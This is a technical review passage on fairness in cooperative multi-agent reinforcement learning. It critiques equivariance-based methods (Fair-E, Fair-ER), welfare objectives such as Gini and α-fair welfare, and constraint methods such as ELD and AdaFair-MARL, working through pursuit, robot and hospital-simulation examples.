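Grupen and colleagues train the pursuers to be interchangeable, rather than splitting payments afterwards. They call this method *Fairness through Equivariance*, or Fair-E, and give a proof that it achieves exact team fairness under certain assumptions. In their experiment, it spread the captures evenly, but the team caught the evader much less often at low speeds. The proof needs some repairs, and the drop in captures probably comes more from how the method imposes symmetry than from fairness itself.

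### From shared parameters to even captures

A joint policy $\pi$ is *equivariant* if, for every state $s$ and every way $\sigma$ of swapping the agents,

$$\pi(\sigma \cdot s) = \sigma \cdot \pi(s)$$

On the left, the agents trade places before the policy chooses their actions, and on the right, they trade actions after the policy chooses. Suppose pursuer 1 is west of the evader and heads east, while pursuer 2 is north of it and heads south. Under an equivariant policy, a pursuer's action depends on its position rather than its label, so if the two traded places, pursuer 1 would head south and pursuer 2 would head east.

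Fair-E gives all the pursuers' networks the same parameters. The proof assumes that the agents are identical in everything that affects performance. It also assumes that their starting positions are *exchangeable*, meaning that any starting arrangement is as likely as the same arrangement with the pursuers swapped. It then has three steps:

1. *Shared parameters make the joint policy equivariant (Theorem 1).* If the pursuers trade places, the same network now produces the traded actions.
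2. *Swapped trajectories are equally likely (Theorem 2).* A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is the chance of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the chance of the action and the chance of the next state. Swapping the pursuers throughout the trajectory changes none of these factors.
3. *Equal likelihood gives team fairness (Theorem 3).* For every trajectory in which pursuer 1 makes the capture, there is an equally likely one in which pursuer 2 makes it. All the pursuers therefore have the same chance of a capture, and the rewards carry no information about identity.

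The same argument applies to any outcome an analyst could record, such as distance travelled, collisions or idle time. A designer who trains a symmetric team doesn't have to decide which of these matters most, and doesn't need a reward vector. But symmetry gives every agent the same prospects, so it doesn't suit a team whose owners have unequal claims.

### Repairing the proof

Sharing parameters is not enough for Theorem 1. Suppose all three pursuers use one network and give it the same input, a list of the positions of pursuers 1, 2 and 3 and the evader, in that order. The network then gives all three the same heading, say 90°. If pursuers 1 and 2 trade places, the list changes, and the heading might become 40°. Under an equivariant policy, pursuers 1 and 2 would swap headings, so both would still have a heading of 90°.

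The theorem holds if each pursuer lists its own position first and the order of its teammates makes no difference. Designers can also build the symmetry into the network. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) shows that if nothing in an attention network's input marks an agent's identity or place in the list, reordering the agents only reorders the outputs.

Giving each agent an identity label removes the fairness guarantee. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the label lets agents with the same network behave differently, so a team could share every parameter and still have one agent that always makes the capture.

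Theorem 2 requires an environment that treats the agents alike. The pursuit task meets this condition because the pursuers have the same speed and the evader's rule adds up a push from each pursuer, regardless of its label. A shared reward alone doesn't guarantee this symmetry. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive agent 1's choice as their reward, so only agent 1 can affect the reward.

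Wang and Lawry treat symmetry of the environment, the policy and the starting distribution as separate conditions. If all three hold, interchangeable agents have the same expected return. For team fairness, the relevant returns are the individual results in the reward vector.

The starting distribution matters as much as the other two. Suppose the robots in the machine example follow the rule "the nearer robot operates". The rule is equivariant, but if A starts every round closer to the machine, A always operates it.

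Agents with different abilities can sometimes meet the conditions too. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider a designer who writes one program for every agent. A random draw then decides which type of agent each copy will control and where it will start. The researchers compare this setup to Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society. The draw gives the copies equal prospects, but it doesn't help an owner whose robot is always slow.

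The last line of Theorem 3 has a gap as well. Grupen and colleagues derive the equation

$$P[R = r \mid Z = z] = P[R = r^\sigma \mid Z = z^\sigma]$$

and conclude that the rewards $R$ must be independent of the identities $Z$. But the equation also holds for a team in which pursuer 3 makes every capture, because it swaps the labels along with the rewards. What they need is $P[R = r] = P[R = r^\sigma]$ with the labels kept fixed. This follows from Theorem 2, so the conclusion stands.

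Even with these repairs, Fair-E guarantees the pursuers equal chances only across all starting positions taken together. From any particular start, the same pursuer might always make the capture.

### One rule, different actions

Grupen and colleagues write that Fair-E enforces $\pi_i(s) = \pi_j(s)$, so that all pursuers take the same action in a given state, whereas roles require them to act differently. But equivariance doesn't require identical actions. In one of the paper's baselines, each pursuer follows a greedy rule and heads straight for the evader. The researchers correctly describe this rule as equivariant, yet two pursuers on opposite sides of the evader head in opposite directions.

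The two robots show how much the difference can matter. Suppose they have no memory and see nothing that tells them apart. If they follow the same rule independently, each operates the machine with the same probability $p$, and the team's expected reward per round is

$$J = 2p(1-p) \leq 0.5$$

The best choice is $p = 0.5$, the saddle point from which ordinary training pushed the robots into fixed roles. The next table compares this with other arrangements, using average results over 100 rounds and assuming that each robot is equally likely to be the nearer one.

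| Rule | Team | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always operates | 100 | −100 | 200 |
| Each robot tosses its own coin | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| The nearer robot operates | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One shared coin picks the operator | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When both robots follow the rule "the nearer robot operates", they take different actions in every round. The team earns as much as it would with a fixed operator, and the robots are equally likely to operate.

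The shared coin works only if the robots respond to it differently, such as when A operates on heads and B on tails. *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) defines a class of policies in which agents see a common random signal but respond to it independently and by identical rules. Robots limited to such policies would still earn at most 0.5, because both would operate with the same probability whichever way the coin lands. The robots could also take turns without using labels if each drew a random number and showed it to the other, and the one with the higher number operated.

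Random draws equalize the robots' totals only roughly. After 100 rounds with a shared coin, the totals would differ by about 24 on average, whereas taking turns leaves no difference. The robots can use memory instead of the shared signal, as in the earlier rule where they toss their own coins until exactly one operates and then alternate.

A robot can also base its choice on the other's. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same kind of two-agent game and finds that the starting parameters can determine which solution independent policies settle on. In a four-agent version, when later agents could see earlier agents' choices, the policies produced every optimal arrangement, while independent policies always settled on one. With the two robots, A would choose by coin toss and B would make the opposite choice. But the team reward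 doesn't make A's coin fair, because the team earns 1 whatever the odds.

### When identical policies are good enough

The reward lost by using identical, independent policies varies greatly between tasks. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses a game that gives a reward of 1 only if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. With $n$ agents, the best shared policy achieves $2/2^n$ of the optimal expected reward, which is a half for two agents, an eighth for four and about 0.2% for ten.

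In another example, by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action *a*, or slightly more if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. If each robot chose *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* otherwise, they would earn the larger reward only 39% of the time. The best policy for all the robots to share is to choose *a*, which earns only slightly less than the larger reward.

*Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) proves more general results for teams of interchangeable decision makers with a common cost. If the problem is convex (roughly, if averaging the members' policies never makes the result worse), some optimal solution has all members follow the same policy. The robots' problem isn't convex, because averaging "operate" and "stay idle" makes each robot decide by its own independent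 coin toss.

Even for non-convex problems, there is provably an optimal randomized joint policy that stays the same when members swap places, though the members' own policies may differ. The shared coin is one such policy. Identical, independent policies are nearly optimal in large teams where only the overall mix of states and actions matters. For example, if about half of 1,000 robots should operate, separate coin tosses usually get within two percentage points of that share.

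Even the best identical policy can be unstable. At $p = 0.5$, neither robot can raise the team's reward by changing its behaviour alone, and Emmons and colleagues prove that this is true of every local optimum among symmetric policies. But if one robot drifts above 0.5, the other does better to operate less, and the robots return to fixed roles. They also prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a symmetric optimum is stable against such joint changes only if it involves no random choices. In randomly generated games with two to five players, between 36% and 60% of the best symmetric solutions were unstable in this way. A designer who trains agents with shared parameters and later lets them learn separately may therefore lose the symmetry.

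### What Fair-E cost the pursuers

Grupen and colleagues found that Fair-E spread captures evenly among the pursuers at speed 1.0, whereas one pursuer made most of the captures in the unconstrained shared-reward team. Fair-E also had a better fairness score than that team at all the other speeds tested.

Below a speed of 0.9, however, Fair-E's capture rate fell steeply, while the unconstrained team maintained its capture rate down to about 0.5. The unconstrained team's unfairness score was already low at these speeds, so Fair-E lost the most captures where it had the least measured unfairness to remove.

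A designer could make the unconstrained team fair without losing any captures by drawing lots before each episode to decide which of the three trained networks controls which pursuer. Because the pursuers are identical and their starting positions are exchangeable, the capture rate would stay the same, and each pursuer would have a one-in-three chance of being the capturer. The team would therefore be exactly fair at every speed. Grupen and colleagues conclude that Fair-E always gives up performance to preserve fairness, but they did not test this lottery.

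A lottery would leave the roles unequal within each episode, but Fair-E doesn't guarantee equality within an episode either. The lottery would also require the owners to let their robots run one another's networks.

Roles based on position could achieve the same without a lottery. Because the pursuers are identical, if two of them trade places, the best joint action for the new arrangement is the old one with their headings swapped. Applying this rule to every arrangement gives an equivariant policy that does as well as the best team with fixed roles, as long as every pursuer can see the whole state.

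The exception is a tie, where two pursuers have exactly the same position and heading, so a deterministic equivariant policy must treat them alike. Adding random noise to the input can break ties. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) warns that the network then has to learn to give the same output for many different noise values, but proves that for some symmetries no method of a certain kind can do better than noise.

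So team fairness did not have to reduce captures. The pursuers' lower capture rate has two likely explanations, and the paper doesn't describe the network's inputs in enough detail to choose between them. One is that the pursuers all took the same heading at every step, which would have kept them in the same formation throughout the chase and prevented them from closing in from several sides. The other is that they acted on their own positions, in which case a good equivariant policy existed but training failed to find it. Such a policy may be hard to learn because a small movement can change which pursuer should make the capture, whereas a team with fixed roles never has to switch.

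Symmetry can also make learning easier. *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol and Oliehoek, 2021) presents networks that respect the symmetries of a cooperative task. For example, rotating the whole scene only rearranges the best joint action. Agents could still act on local information, and on symmetric tasks the networks learned from less data than networks without built-in symmetry. The study didn't measure fairness, but its results make it less likely that symmetry itself caused Fair-E's losses.

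### A penalty instead of a constraint

Since Fair-E offers no middle ground, Grupen and colleagues also propose *Fairness through Equivariance Regularization*, or Fair-ER. Each pursuer keeps its own network, and training penalizes pursuer $i$ for choosing a different heading from its teammates:

$$J_{\text{eqv}} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathbb{E}_{j \neq i}\left[1 - \cos\left(\pi_i(s) - \pi_j(s)\right)\right]\right]$$

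For two pursuers, the penalty is 0 if they have the same heading, 1 if their headings are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the ordinary objective. The same $\lambda$ has less effect if the rewards are larger, so a value that works in one task may not suit another.

The researchers use a cosine because squared error treats headings just either side of 0° as far apart. Headings of 1° and 359° are only 2° apart, but the numbers differ by 358, so the squared error is 128,164 instead of 4. Training would then turn the pursuers the long way round to make their headings match. The cosine avoids this, but it isn't convex over the full range of headings, contrary to the paper's claim. Its correction is proportional to the sine of the difference between headings, so it is strongest at a difference of 90° and disappears when the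 headings are exactly opposite, where the penalty is largest.

The printed objective also has a sign error. It reads

$$J(\phi_i) + \lambda J_{\text{eqv}}$$

where $J(\phi_i)$ is the return that training maximizes. With a positive $\lambda$, this would reward pursuers for choosing different headings. The penalty should be subtracted. Grupen repeats the formula unchanged in his dissertation. The experiments probably used the correct sign, because a larger $\lambda$ made the teams fairer.

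More seriously, the formula measures how alike the pursuers' actions are, not how symmetric their joint policy is. Two greedy pursuers on opposite sides of the evader get the maximum penalty of 2, although their rule is perfectly equivariant. Fair-ER therefore discourages closing in from several sides, which slow pursuers need to do.

The table summarizes the results for all the shared-reward teams and the greedy rule.

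| Team | Distribution of captures | Capture rate as speed falls |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Mostly one pursuer at speed 1.0 | Holds until about 0.5 |
| Fair-ER, $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 | Fairer than with no constraint | Holds until about 0.7 |
| Fair-ER, $\lambda = 0.9$ | About as fair as Fair-E | Like Fair-E or worse |
| Fair-E | Even | Falls steeply below 0.9 |
| Greedy rule | Even | Low |

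Grupen and colleagues found that at speeds of 0.8 and above, fairness reduced the capture rate little or not at all across the range of weights. At lower speeds, larger weights quickly reduced the capture rate. At $\lambda = 1$, the team did worse than under Fair-E. Designers have to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error, which the researchers list as a limitation.

The finding of little or no loss is also uncertain, because the experiments could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. With 500 test episodes at each speed (100 for each of five seeds), a capture rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. Differences between training runs add to this error, and five seeds give only a rough estimate of their size.

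### Penalizing asymmetry directly

A penalty could instead compare what the team does before and after its members trade places. Thakur and Singhal tested one in a task where agents share a reward for covering landmarks. During training, they shuffled the order in which the network received the agents' observations, undid the shuffle in the outputs and penalized any change:

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \left\| P^{-1} f(PX) - f(X) \right\|^2$$

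Here $X$ contains the agents' inputs, $P$ is the shuffle and $f$ gives the network's scores for each agent's possible actions. The table shows averages over three seeds for teams of three agents. The network also received identity and position labels, so it could learn to treat the agents differently.

| Penalty weight | Return | Agents whose action changed after a shuffle | Steps in which all agents chose the same action |
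|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −34.7 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.01 | −41.8 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.05 | −34.1 | 11% | 88% |

The penalty made the policy more symmetric mostly by making the agents act alike. If the network gives every agent the same scores whatever the situation, shuffling has no effect and the penalty is zero. A low score on a symmetry test is therefore weak evidence that a team has learned to assign roles by position. An analyst should also check how often the agents' actions differ.

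It is less clear how much this uniformity harmed the team. The returns at a weight of 0.05 had a standard deviation of 17 across seeds, and the three averages hardly differ relative to that spread. In a single run with four agents, a weight of 0.01 led all four to choose the same action at every step. That team still had the highest return of the six tested (−28.0, compared with −58.4 without a penalty). Thakur and Singhal suggest that networks with built-in symmetry may not need a strong penalty.

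Built-in symmetry can be too rigid if the task is only partly symmetric, for example if one robot has a worn motor that matters only on slopes. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a possible approach for a single agent. It trains two models to predict what happens next, one of which must respect the symmetry. Where their predictions differ most, the method treats the symmetry as broken and uses an unconstrained policy. The fairness proof would no longer apply if this method were adapted to teams, because agents could settle into fixed roles wherever the policy is unconstrained.

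### Is fairness cheap for skilled teams?

Grupen and colleagues conclude from the Fair-ER results that fairness barely reduces team performance when agents are highly skilled, but reduces it more as skill falls. Their only measure of skill is speed, and slower pursuers are both less able and more dependent on one another. Above a speed of 1.0, pursuers can hunt alone, so it hardly matters how the team divides the work. At 0.6, they need to approach from different directions, which Fair-ER penalizes.

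The two-robot example suggests that dependence between the robots' actions matters more than their ability. Each can operate the machine perfectly, but if they follow identical rules independently, they lose half the possible reward. With the same skills and a shared coin, they lose nothing. How much reward a team loses under symmetric policies depends on whether the task requires different actions and whether the agents have a fair way to decide who does what.

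The evidence also covers only one task and one team size. The chapter on fairness in Grupen's dissertation reports the same experiment, so it isn't a separate confirmation. Because the researchers tested each trained team at every speed, the results at different speeds are not independent. The results show that this penalty reduced performance more at low speeds in this chase, but not that skilled teams in general lose less performance when they are made fair.

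An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the pursuers at a speed of 0.6 and giving them a fair way to assign roles, such as a random number for each pursuer that all three can see. If a symmetric team then caught the evader as often as the unconstrained one, low skill would not explain why fair teams catch it less often.

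## Making the team fair through welfare objectives and constraints

Symmetric policies make a team fair by making its members interchangeable. Two other approaches change what the agents learn to achieve. A *welfare objective* replaces the team's total with a score that gives more weight to the worst-off agents. A *constraint* keeps the total as the objective but limits how unequal the agents' results may be.

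Welfare objectives and constraints both need a separate measured result for each agent, so someone must first decide what to count. *AdaFair-MARL*, which trains simulated hospital teams, counts the tasks each agent completes and ignores movement. An agent that crosses the ward to fetch equipment is therefore recorded as having the same workload as one already standing beside it. If the only record is the shared reward, every agent has the same result, and neither method has any inequality to correct.

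### Three welfare functions

Suppose $n$ agents have results $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Three welfare functions are common:

- *Maximin* welfare is the result of the worst-off agent, $\min_i u_i$.
- *Generalized Gini* welfare sorts the results from worst to best and gives them decreasing weights. It equals $\sum_k w_k u_{(k)}$, where $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest result and $w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$.
- *α-fair* welfare is $\sum_i U_\alpha(u_i)$, where

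$$U_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1 \\[2ex] \ln u & \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, α-fair welfare is the sum of the agents' utilities. As $\alpha$ grows, worse-off agents get more weight, and in the limit only the worst-off agent counts.

The example of the two robots with one machine shows how the functions differ. Over 100 rounds, the results are (−100, 200) if A always operates the machine and (50, 50) if the robots take turns. The Gini weights below, which follow Zimmer and colleagues, halve with each rank.

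| Score | A always operates | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Maximin | −100 | 50 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 37.5 |
| α-fair, $\alpha = 1$ | Undefined | 7.8 |
| α-fair, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.005 | −0.04 |

Taking turns ranks higher under both maximin and Gini welfare. α-fair welfare with $\alpha = 1$ is undefined for the first arrangement because it requires the logarithm of −100. With $\alpha = 2$, the formula becomes $-1/u$, which is defined for −100 but reverses the ranking. Zimmer and colleagues had this problem with traffic lights, where rewards are negative waiting times, and used only Gini welfare there.

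A designer can make every result positive by adding a constant, but the size of the constant affects how much inequality matters. If the designer adds 101 before taking logarithms, (−100, 200) scores the same as about −84 for each robot, so the team would give up more than its whole gain to make the results equal. If the designer adds 1,000, (−100, 200) scores the same as about 39 each, so the team would give up only about a fifth of its total.

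Zimmer and colleagues require a fair welfare function to have three properties. Its score must stay the same when two users swap results, rise when one user gains and nobody loses, and rise when a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one narrows the gap between them. Gini welfare has all three properties. Maximin welfare doesn't always rise when one user gains and nobody loses, since it gives (50, 50) and (50, 80) the same score. Making someone worse off never raises any of these welfare scores, but it can raise a fairness index such as Jain's.

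### Why a better score may not change the roles

Training follows the slope of the welfare score. Gini welfare weights each agent's result by its rank, so with the weights above, a gain for the worse-off robot counts twice as much as an equal gain for the other.

This may not be enough to break up fixed roles. Suppose A always operates the machine. If A alone stops for one round, nobody operates it. If B alone starts operating for one round, both robots get 0. Either way, A gains 1 and B loses 2. With a weight of 1/2 on A, the worse-off robot, and 1/4 on B, the gain and the loss cancel out. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, either change lowers the score by 0.2, so robots that learn by small separate changes keep their fixed roles, although fixed roles score 20 and taking turns scores 50. In this example, the worse-off robot's result must count more than twice as much as the other's before either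 change raises the score.

Zimmer and colleagues apply the welfare function to each user's *expected* result, which is an ex ante standard. If a coin toss before each 100-round episode picks the operator, each robot's expected result is 50, and the team gets the highest possible fairness score even though one robot ends every episode at −100 and the other at 200. A designer who wants equal results within an episode has to score each episode and then average the scores.

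### FEN and SOTO

The Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), which Jiang and Lu introduced in 2019, was an early and influential method. It doesn't use a welfare function. Instead, each agent learns from a *fair-efficient reward*:

$$\hat{r}_i = \frac{\bar{u}/c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar{u} - 1|}$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's average reward per step so far, $\bar{u}$ is the average across all agents, $c$ is the most an agent can earn in one step, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. In the task where four agents share one resource, $\bar{u}$ is 0.25 when the resource is always in use. An agent with an equal share then gets a fair-efficient reward of 2.5, while an agent with twice that share or with nothing gets 0.23. If the agents share equally but leave the resource idle half the time, each gets 1.25.

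A single policy had trouble learning from this reward, because the right action depends on how the agent is doing relative to the others. FEN therefore splits the job:

1. Each agent estimates the team average by repeatedly comparing its own estimate with those of nearby agents.
2. Every 25 or 50 steps, the agent's *controller* picks one of four sub-policies to act until the next choice.
3. The first sub-policy learns to maximize the agent's ordinary reward. The other three learn varied behaviour that the controller can tell apart.
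4. The controller learns from the fair-efficient reward.

Trained controllers mostly picked the first sub-policy when the agent was below average and another when it was above. Without the controller, agents kept the shared resource in use 57% of the time, compared with 90% for the full method.

Fairness came with a higher total catch in a second task, where ten agents hunt "ghosts" and grow larger and faster with each catch. Selfish agents caught 791 ghosts in total, with individual catches ranging from 1 to 202. FEN agents caught 830, with each agent catching between 79 and 94. The FEN agents stayed similar in size, whereas the larger selfish agents caught most of their group's ghosts. Agents that learned from the group's average reward caught only 527, with individual catches ranging from 2 to 126.

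SOTO ("self-oriented, team-oriented"), which Zimmer and colleagues published in 2021, trains agents directly on a welfare function. Each agent has two networks. The self-oriented network learns to improve results for the users that the agent serves, and it recommends an action. The team-oriented network receives that recommendation, along with information about how well neighbouring agents' users are doing, and learns to raise the welfare score. An agent whose users are behind can follow the recommendation, while one whose users are ahead can learn to give way.

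At the start of training, the self-oriented network makes all the decisions. Its chance of making each decision falls steadily to zero by the halfway point, so agents learn how to get results before they learn how to share them. In the ghost hunt, agents with both networks had higher totals and more equal results than agents with only the team-oriented one. SOTO with Gini welfare also beat FEN on both measures. However, the method assumes that each user's result depends on one agent, which rarely holds in a closely coordinated team. In the pursuit task, a pursuer's captures depend on the herders.

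### Newer training methods

FEN and SOTO both build on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to a policy small. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) try to make PPO fair without the extra networks. They train one ordinary policy per agent and weight each agent's updates by that agent's rank under Gini welfare. A second version lets agents share information through attention. The researchers report higher totals and more equal results than FEN or SOTO in the ghost hunt and a small grid task with three agents.

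The method's effect in a shared-reward team is less clear. Siddique and colleagues estimate an agent's results using the team reward in place of the agent's own reward. If every agent's result is the same number, sorting the results has no effect and Gini welfare is the team reward multiplied by a constant. Any fairness would then have to come from differences in the agents' estimates.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from PPO's objective:

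$$a\,|\bar{G}_1 - \bar{G}_0| + b\,|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0|$$

$\bar{G}_1$ and $\bar{G}_0$ are the average rewards that two groups received in the last episode, and $\bar{V}_1$ and $\bar{V}_0$ are the average rewards that the method predicts for them. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much past and future gaps count.

One test is a simulated hospital that admits 300 patients a day. Three agents assign escorts, send patients to wards and move doctors between wards. The groups to be treated fairly are patients with and without impaired mobility, who are not members of the team.

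| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.8 |
| Fair-PPO, smallest gap | 68.7 | 5.3 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.8 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.1 |

La Malfa and colleagues present this as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, but the evidence for a trade-off is weak. Ordinary PPO treats only 63.9 patients a day in the paper's second set of results, so the drop from 105.9 to 68.7 could easily be variation between runs. A small gap is also a poor guide to how impaired patients fared, since they may have been better off under SOTO, which treated more than three times as many people.

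The penalty is also doubtful. Rewards already received are fixed numbers, so subtracting their gap doesn't change the direction of the update. Training can shrink the second part of the penalty by making the predictions more alike, without changing how patients are treated. The method's effect therefore depends on details of the code that aren't in the formula.

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (June 2026) offers stronger mathematical guarantees. It starts from each agent's *advantage* $A_j$, which measures how much better a joint action is for agent $j$ than what the current policies would achieve on average. It then combines these into one *fair advantage* that all the agents try to raise:

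$$A_F = \sum_j \frac{A_j}{(\nu + V_j)^\alpha}$$

Here $V_j$ is the agent's expected return and $\nu$ is a small positive constant. If one agent's expected return is 10 and another's is 100, a gain for the first counts about ten times as much as an equal gain for the second at $\alpha = 1$, and about a hundred times as much at $\alpha = 2$. The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the changes earlier agents have just made. A limit on the size of each change (the "trust region") keeps the estimates reliable.

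The paper proves that, if the calculations are exact, no round of updates lowers the α-fair objective and the policies approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own policy. But an equilibrium can be unfair. For example, if a designer adds more than 400 to each robot's total before taking logarithms, it is an equilibrium for A to always operate the machine, even though taking turns scores higher.

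The theory requires positive rewards and agents that see the full state. Training became unstable when $\alpha$ was above 1, because the objective then depended mostly on the worst learners, whose estimates were volatile. In the apple game Cleanup, the earlier method by Xu and colleagues, which lacks this theoretical guarantee, seemed to do better.

### How a constraint works

A welfare function trades equality against the total at a rate that the designer chooses in advance. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses the most inequality to allow, $L$, and the agents solve

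$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\pi) \leq L$$

where $J$ is the team's return and $I$ is a measure of inequality. In practice the agents maximize $J - \lambda(I - L)$. The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of inequality, and training adjusts it with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(I - L)\right)$$

The price rises while the team breaks the limit and falls once it meets the limit.

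Suppose the designer lets the two robots' totals differ by at most 30 over 100 rounds and sets $\eta$ to 0.001. The multiplier starts at 0, and A always operates the machine, so the gap is 300. The first update is

$$\lambda = 0 + 0.001 \times (300 - 30) = 0.27$$

The fixed arrangement now scores $100 - 0.27 \times 270 = 27.1$, while taking turns scores 108.1. But if one robot changes its action in a single round, the team loses 1 and the gap shrinks by 3, so the score changes by $-1 + 0.27 \times 3 = -0.19$ and neither robot has a reason to change alone.

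Since the gap is still 300, the next update raises $\lambda$ to 0.54. The same change now raises the score by 0.62, so the robots start to leave their fixed roles. A fixed penalty of 0.27 would never have moved them. If they reach taking turns, the gap is 0 and $\lambda$ falls by 0.03 with each update. (The robots could also meet the limit by leaving the machine idle. Only the return $J$ counts against that.)

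### The Equity-Lagrangian Dual method

Nguyen and colleagues add a constraint of this kind to existing training methods. Their Equity-Lagrangian Dual (ELD) update limits the expected Minimum Reallocation of Excess, their own inequality score. Every few episodes, it compares the score with the limit and adjusts the multiplier. It then lowers the learning signal of agents whose results were too far above or below the average. The network design stays the same.

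In a team of two, both agents are always equally far from their average, so this score is zero and the multiplier would never rise.

The table shows results for four agents that share one server, before and after adding ELD. COMA and WQMIX are standard methods for training cooperative teams, and the SOTO version uses Gini welfare.

| Method | Time server was in use | Least-served agent's time | Coefficient of variation |
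|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 98% → 95% | 0% → 3% | 1.43 → 0.99 |
| FEN | 93% → 94% | 3% → 5% | 1.04 → 0.81 |
| SOTO | 99% → 99% | 0% → 0% | 1.71 → 1.44 |
| WQMIX | 35% → 78% | 6% → 3% | 0.22 → 0.98 |

ELD made three of the four methods more equal with little or no drop in server use. Adding it to the fourth, WQMIX, more than doubled the time the server was busy but made the results much less equal. None of the teams came close to equality. The least-served agent did best under FEN with ELD, where it had the server 5% of the time and the best-served agent had it 52% of the time. An equal share would have been about 24%. These figures don't support Nguyen and colleagues' description of the method as enforcing equity.

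The starting figures also conflict with earlier studies. In Jiang and Lu's own test of this task, FEN had a coefficient of variation of 0.17, compared with 1.04 here. Zimmer and colleagues found that WQMIX gave the least equal results of the methods they compared, but here it started with the most equal results of the four. Rankings of these methods seem to depend heavily on how each research group implements and tunes them.

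### Workload and skill in hospital teams

*AdaFair-MARL* applies a constraint to a team with a true shared reward. Three agents resuscitate a simulated patient by fetching a backboard, placing it under the patient, performing chest compressions, fetching a breathing mask and giving rescue breaths, in that order. The team earns a reward for each completed step. The constraint requires Jain's index for the agents' workloads to be at least a threshold $\tau$, and training adjusts the constraint's multiplier up to a cap of 20.

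The thresholds still allow large differences in workload. Even the strictest, 0.85, lets one agent do three times as much as another, because workloads of 3, 2 and 1 give an index of 0.86. A threshold of 0.55 allows workloads of 6, 1 and 1.

| Training | Task success | Jain's index for workload |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward only | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
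| Constraint, $\tau = 0.55$ | 93% | 0.60 |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.65$ | 90% | 0.64 |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.75$ | 90% | 0.67 |
| Constraint, $\tau = 0.85$ | 86% | 0.93 |

With the shared reward alone, the index was at its minimum for three agents, so one agent did essentially all the counted work. Every fairness method spread the work more evenly and kept the success rate at or above 83%. The loosest constraint had the highest success rate, and the strictest had a rate about seven percentage points lower. With five runs per method, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

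The study also reports that teams met the constraint in at least 99% of test episodes at every threshold. That can't be right for $\tau = 0.75$, because the average index was 0.67, and it would be at least 0.74 if 99% of episodes had reached 0.75. The two figures may come from different episodes or different ways of counting work. The paper's theory doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its optimality result assumes a convex problem, and training neural networks is not convex.

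The comparison also doesn't show that adjusting the multiplier caused the improvement. A fixed weight of 30 produced an index of only 0.47, while a multiplier that never exceeded 20 produced 0.93. The fixed penalty probably measures imbalance differently, so the two weights aren't comparable.

Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, define fairness as both a balanced workload and a match between tasks and skills. Their experiments, in the same hospital simulator, suggest that pursuing balance alone may leave agents with tasks that don't match their skills.

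Suppose a team has ten rounds of compressions to perform and ten pieces of equipment to fetch. One agent performs compressions correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and they are equally good at fetching. If each does half of each job, 70% of the compressions are correct. If the skilled agent does all the compressions and the other does all the fetching, 90% of the compressions are correct. A workload index rates the two plans as equally fair because each agent does ten tasks in both.

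But matching tasks to skills serves the patient, and it isn't obviously a matter of fairness between the agents. If compressions are more tiring than fetching, the better plan gives all the tiring work to the skilled agent. Ekpo and colleagues also mention overusing highly skilled agents as a harm to prevent. A designer would notice this overuse by measuring effort instead of counting tasks.

### Fair goals for moving agents

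Designers can sometimes build fairness into the tasks that agents practise. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents to spread out over a set of goals, one agent to each, and wanted them to travel similar distances.

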